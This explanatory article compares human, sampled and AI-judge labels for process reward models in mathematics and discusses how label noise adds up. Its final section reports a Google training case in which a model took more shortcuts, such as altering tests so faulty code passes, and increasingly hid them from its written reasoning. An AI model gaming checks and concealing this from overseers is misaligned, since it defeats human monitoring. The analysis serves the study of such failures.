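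Developers can use the scores to select outputs or to train the model that writes them. To select, they have a model write many solutions and keep the one with the highest score. Uesato and colleagues used the scores for training. At each step, their model wrote 96 candidates and continued from the one the reward model scored highest. They then trained the model to imitate the finished solutions. A mistake in the reward model affects the choice at hand during selection, but during training it can change how the model reasons from then on.

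### DeepMind's labels for grade-school problems

For DeepMind's 2022 project, Uesato and colleagues accepted 21 of 91 candidate annotators after a short test. They later discarded the work of four who had agreed with other annotators on fewer than 75% of the solutions they shared. This removed about a fifth of the training data and left 1,560 labelled solutions. The remaining annotators agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.915. These figures are slightly too favourable, because the researchers measured them on the same solutions they had used to decide whose work to discard.

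Annotators could see the reference solution, and it seems to have influenced some of them. At first, the researchers also asked annotators to rewrite the mistaken step, but some rewrites stayed too close to the reference solution even when the model had taken a different, valid route. The researchers later dropped this task.

People agreed much less about solutions that reached the right answer. Two raters agreed 87% of the time on whether all the reasoning in such a solution was correct, but kappa was only 0.34. If both raters flagged solutions equally often, these figures imply that each flagged about 11% of them, and that when one flagged a solution, the other did so only about 40% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a wrong answer usually comes with a clear-cut mistake, while mistakes that leave the answer intact are subtler. Some flags were also trivial. In one of the paper's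 five randomly chosen examples, the annotator objected to a blank line in a solution that the researchers considered correct.

This disagreement limits what the project can show about the value of step labels. The researchers compared a process reward model with an outcome reward model, which learns only from whether final answers are right. The final answer was wrong for 14.1% of problems when the process model selected solutions and for 14.8% when the outcome model did. Among solutions with right answers, raters found faulty reasoning in 3.5% for the process model and 4.4% for the outcome model. But the 3.5% is an average over two raters who judged 200 solutions. Of these, 13 were flagged by at least one rater and only one by both. Because the raters disagreed this much, the difference of less than one percentage point between the models means little.

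Larger differences are easier to trust. Without a reward model, a model trained only on final answers used faulty reasoning in 19.8% of its solutions with right answers, compared with 11.4% for a model trained to imitate human-written solutions. The model trained only on final answers has the higher rate whether one rater or both must find the fault.

### OpenAI's PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues collected far more labels, on harder mathematics problems. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions, from labellers who knew the correct final answers.

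In the first phase, labellers judged candidates for each next step of a solution and could write their own if all the candidates were bad. Many candidates were repetitive, and some solutions went on for many reasonable steps that made little progress. Labellers spent much of their time on these, so the first phase produced only about 5% of the dataset.

In the second phase, the model wrote whole solutions in advance and labellers stopped at the first bad step. The researchers chose solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from their latest reward model. The reward model had therefore misjudged at least one step in each solution, so labelling these solutions was likely to teach it something. A smaller experiment suggested that labels on solutions chosen this way were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on randomly chosen ones.

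Lightman and colleagues made the change because of cost and boredom. They do not compare how accurate the labels were in the two phases, so PRM800K doesn't show whether people judge a step better when the rest of the solution exists. The change also let experienced labellers expect an error before reading a solution, because only 13% of solutions in the second phase ended correctly, compared with 85% in the first. That expectation probably helped them find real errors, but it may also have led them to object to sound steps in the few correct solutions.

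Before the second phase, each labeller judged 30 test questions and had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. The researchers kept mixing in such questions and removed labellers whose work became too poor. Most labellers may have done much better than 75%, but the paper doesn't report how often labellers agreed with one another.

The resulting reward model was still useful. Choosing among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, it picked one with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting, which picks the most common answer.

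The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison with models trained on the same solutions. Step labels again worked better than outcome labels. But the large reward model supplied the labels, so they all followed the same standard. The result shows that consistent step labels are useful, but not how much of the benefit remains when labellers disagree.

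### How labelling errors add up

Even a low error rate per step can spoil many solutions. Suppose each label is right 95% of the time and mistakes are independent. The chance that all ten labels on a ten-step solution are right is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

A majority vote of three raters goes wrong only if at least two of them make a mistake on the same step. It is right with probability:

0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05 ≈ 0.993

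All ten majority labels are then right 93% of the time, but this improvement depends on the raters making different errors. Suppose all three make the same error on 4% of steps, and separate errors bring each rater's error rate up to 5%. The majority vote then removes almost all the separate errors but none of the shared ones.

| Labels from | All 10 labels right | All 50 labels right |
|---|---|---|
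| One rater | 60% | 8% |
| Three raters, independent mistakes | 93% | 70% |
| Three raters, mostly shared mistakes | 66% | 13% |

The assumption that mistakes are independent from step to step is also doubtful, so the true figures could be better or worse. If mistakes cluster in a few confusing solutions, more solutions will have perfect labels. For example, 1,000 ten-step solutions with a 5% error rate contain 500 wrong labels. These would affect about 400 solutions if spread at random, but only 100 if they came five to a solution.

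When labellers mark only the first error, one oversight can give several consecutive steps the wrong label. DeepMind's rule counts every step before the marked one as correct and the rest as incorrect. If the first real error is at step 3, but a labeller misses it and marks another at step 7, steps 3 to 6 are wrongly labelled correct.

The annotators for ProcessBench were unanimous much more often about sound solutions than about faulty ones, which suggests that people miss errors more often than they mark correct steps as wrong. A reward model trained on such labels would tend to be too lenient. Lightman and colleagues noticed that theirs was slightly lenient, so when they used it to label steps for smaller models, they treated a step as incorrect if the reward model gave it more than a 20% chance of being bad.

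### What a model can learn from noisy labels

Imperfect labels can still train a good reward model. Suppose labellers mark sound steps 1 and faulty steps 0, but get 20% of labels wrong at random. Sound steps then have an average label of 0.8 and faulty steps 0.2. A model trained on enough examples will still score sound steps higher, although it will need more examples than with perfect labels.

A reward model can become more accurate than the labels it learns from. In DeepMind's project, the outcome reward model learned from very crude labels. Every step of a solution received the label of its final answer, so a sound first step in a failed solution was labelled incorrect. Yet the model's judgments matched human step labels 85% of the time and outcome labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They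 warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where a faulty step seldom leads to the right answer.

Averaging labels doesn't help when labellers make the same mistake. If most of them accept a certain kind of invalid algebra, the average label for such steps will be close to 1. Collecting more labels from the same people will only make the model more confident that these steps are fine.

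One of the mistakes that OpenAI's reward model missed sounds reasonable enough that a labeller in a hurry could miss it too. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice puts a random ball into Bob's bag, and Bob then puts a random ball from his bag into hers. The solution gives five ways for the bags to end up with the same contents, one per colour. There are ten, because Bob has two balls of the colour that Alice gave him and can return either.

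These blind spots matter more when the reward model is used to select from many solutions. A solution with an obvious error gets a low score, but one with an error the model doesn't detect keeps its high score and may be selected. On the easiest problems, OpenAI's outcome reward model did slightly worse when it had more solutions to choose from, because some incorrect ones happened to score highly. The process reward model did not decline on those problems, though in principle a shared mistake in its labels could cause the same effect.

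The difference between random and shared mistakes also affects how developers should spend a labelling budget. For training, labelling three solutions once may be better than labelling one solution three times, because extra variety is useful and random mistakes average out. Test labels need more checking, since a wrong one can count against the better model. Similarly, Uesato and colleagues had a second person label only 20% of their training problems but all the solutions they used for evaluation. Neither labelling more solutions nor adding a second labeller corrects a shared mistake. That requires someone with different knowledge or a formal check.

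### Labels from sampled continuations

Human labels are expensive, so many developers generate labels automatically. A common method is to sample continuations from each step and count how many reach the right answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes two ways to turn the count into a label. A soft label is the share of continuations that succeed, while a hard label marks the step correct if at least one succeeds.

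Both measure the chance of future success, which can differ from the correctness of the step. A capable model may recover from a wrong step, and a weak model may fail after a sound one. If a model recovers from a wrong step 20% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 83%, so the wrong step will usually be labeled "correct". If a problem is so hard that the model succeeds only 10% of the time after a good step, the chance that all eight continuations fail and the good step is labeled "incorrect" is 0.9⁸ ≈ 43%.

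*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels with the human labels in PRM800K. They matched 61–67% of the time, depending on which of seven models wrote the continuations. Larger models did not consistently produce closer matches. Labels from a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters matched the human labels exactly as often as labels from one with 1.5 billion. This is understandable, because a stronger model fails less often after correct steps but also recovers more often from wrong ones.

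The chance of future success is still the right quantity for some purposes, such as deciding which of several unfinished solutions to continue. But these scores should not be multiplied together. If a solution has a 90% chance of success after each of three steps, its chance is still 90%, while the product of the three scores is 73%. For scores of this kind, *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models* recommends using only the last one.

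Human labellers can also mix up the two quantities. People who compared routes in the delivery game took the van's prospects into account, and a labeller may similarly mark down a valid step because it doesn't lead towards a solution. OpenAI let its labellers mark some of these steps "neutral" instead.

### People, sampled continuations and AI judges

The Qwen team trained reward models on labels from three sources and tested them in two ways. The first test was ProcessBench, whose F1 score combines the share of faulty solutions in which a model locates the first error with the share of error-free solutions it accepts. In the second test, each reward model chose one of eight solutions, and the researchers checked only the final answer.

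| Source of labels | Training samples | F1 on ProcessBench | Right answers, best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| AI judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The reward model trained on human labels was best at finding errors, with less than a third of the data, but worst at picking right answers. The differences in the last column are small, and majority voting scored 66.2%, higher than all three reward models. The Qwen team attributes the reversal to solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. A strict reward model rejects these solutions, which lowers its score when the test checks only answers.

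The comparison between sampled continuations and the AI judge is the fairest, because both were used to label the same solutions. The human labels covered different solutions, which OpenAI had chosen because their errors were hard to detect, and this may explain part of the human labels' advantage. ProcessBench also uses human labels as its standard, so it may favour a model that learned from people with similar ideas about what counts as an error.

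The AI judge in this comparison was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which scored 61.2 on ProcessBench when the researchers had it find errors directly. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, scored 87.9. Newer models would probably supply better labels, so people may no longer rank above AI judges.

Combining automatic methods also helps. The Qwen team kept only solutions for which the sampled continuations and the AI judge identified the same step as the first error. This removed about 60% of the data, and a reward model trained on the rest did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. The team's final model of the same size, trained on a larger dataset filtered this way, scored 73.5, compared with 56.5 for the model trained on human labels.

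Such a filter has the same weakness as discarding contested human labels, because the remaining solutions are likely to be the easier ones. It also can't detect a mistake that both methods make. Qwen models wrote the continuations and served as the judge, so the two methods may well make some of the same mistakes.

Xie and colleagues tried to correct sampled labels instead of discarding them. An AI judge first checked whether each successful continuation had explicitly repaired the step being labeled. If it had, the continuation no longer counted as evidence that the step was correct. This raised agreement with human labels to 67–71%. They then repeatedly trained a reward model, had it score its own training steps, and replaced a label with the model's score wherever the two differed by more than a set amount. The F1 score on ProcessBench rose from 30.4 with the original labels to 44.3 after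 the check for repairs and 57.4 after the repeated training.

Xie and colleagues justify the replacements by saying that few wrong labels remain after the check, so a strong disagreement more likely means that the label is wrong. However, nearly a third of the checked labels still differed from the human ones in their own comparison, which makes this hard to accept. The gain suggests that the method works anyway, perhaps because many of the remaining mistakes were too random for the model to learn. But if the labels are consistently wrong about one kind of step, the model will learn the same mistake, and the method won't correct those labels because the model's predictions will match them.

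Developers can miss such problems if they check only final answers. The Qwen team looked at solutions with a right answer and a faulty step, and most of the publicly available reward models they tested located the error in fewer than 30%. Four of the models gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions, which suggests that they were mainly judging the answer. A person with an answer key can also start to judge steps by the answer. Uesato and colleagues point out that someone who evaluates a step may be judging the step itself or relying on the outcome. If they rely on the outcome, a label that looks like process supervision is partly outcome supervision.

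### Rewarding how reasoning looks

Supporters of process supervision hope it will also make models safer. Lightman and colleagues argue that it rewards reasoning that people endorse, whereas outcome supervision can reward any method that produces a good result. Uesato and colleagues add that a model has less reason to manipulate its users if people judge each action when it happens, because influencing those people's later opinions brings no reward. This benefit is weaker if labellers see the result before judging the steps, as annotators of finished trajectories do.

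Both arguments assume that people are judging what the model does. Uesato and colleagues caution that written reasoning may not match the process inside the model. The written steps of a mathematical solution are at least part of the product, and a reader can check them. But with an agent, a labeller may approve a harmless-sounding explanation for a bad action.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to earn a high score without doing the task as intended, such as changing a test so that faulty code passes. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, gives these figures:

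| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. If the signs in the solutions fairly measure the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. The number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to about 80. The telltale words fell much more, perhaps because the model became vaguer about many of the shortcuts it still mentioned.

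The evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about shortcuts is fairly good. In a comparable Google run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. But this was a small training run that did not produce a released model, and Google does not say that the penalty came from human step labels. The effect could be much larger or smaller when people judge the steps.

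Human labellers could create the same incentive, and their unreliability would strengthen it. Suppose they reject 90% of the shortcuts that an agent admits and 30% of those it doesn't mention. The agent can then avoid two-thirds of the rejections by not admitting its shortcuts, even though no labeller wanted to reward concealment. Labelling only the reasoning, however carefully, wouldn't solve this, because the reasoning no longer contains the admission.

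Dragan and Popa present the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Developers can follow the same policy and still use process supervision by labelling an agent's actions, or the solution steps that a model presents to the user. They could not correct bad reasoning directly, and labellers would have to find shortcuts in the actions, but the reasoning would remain more useful to someone checking what the agent is about to do.
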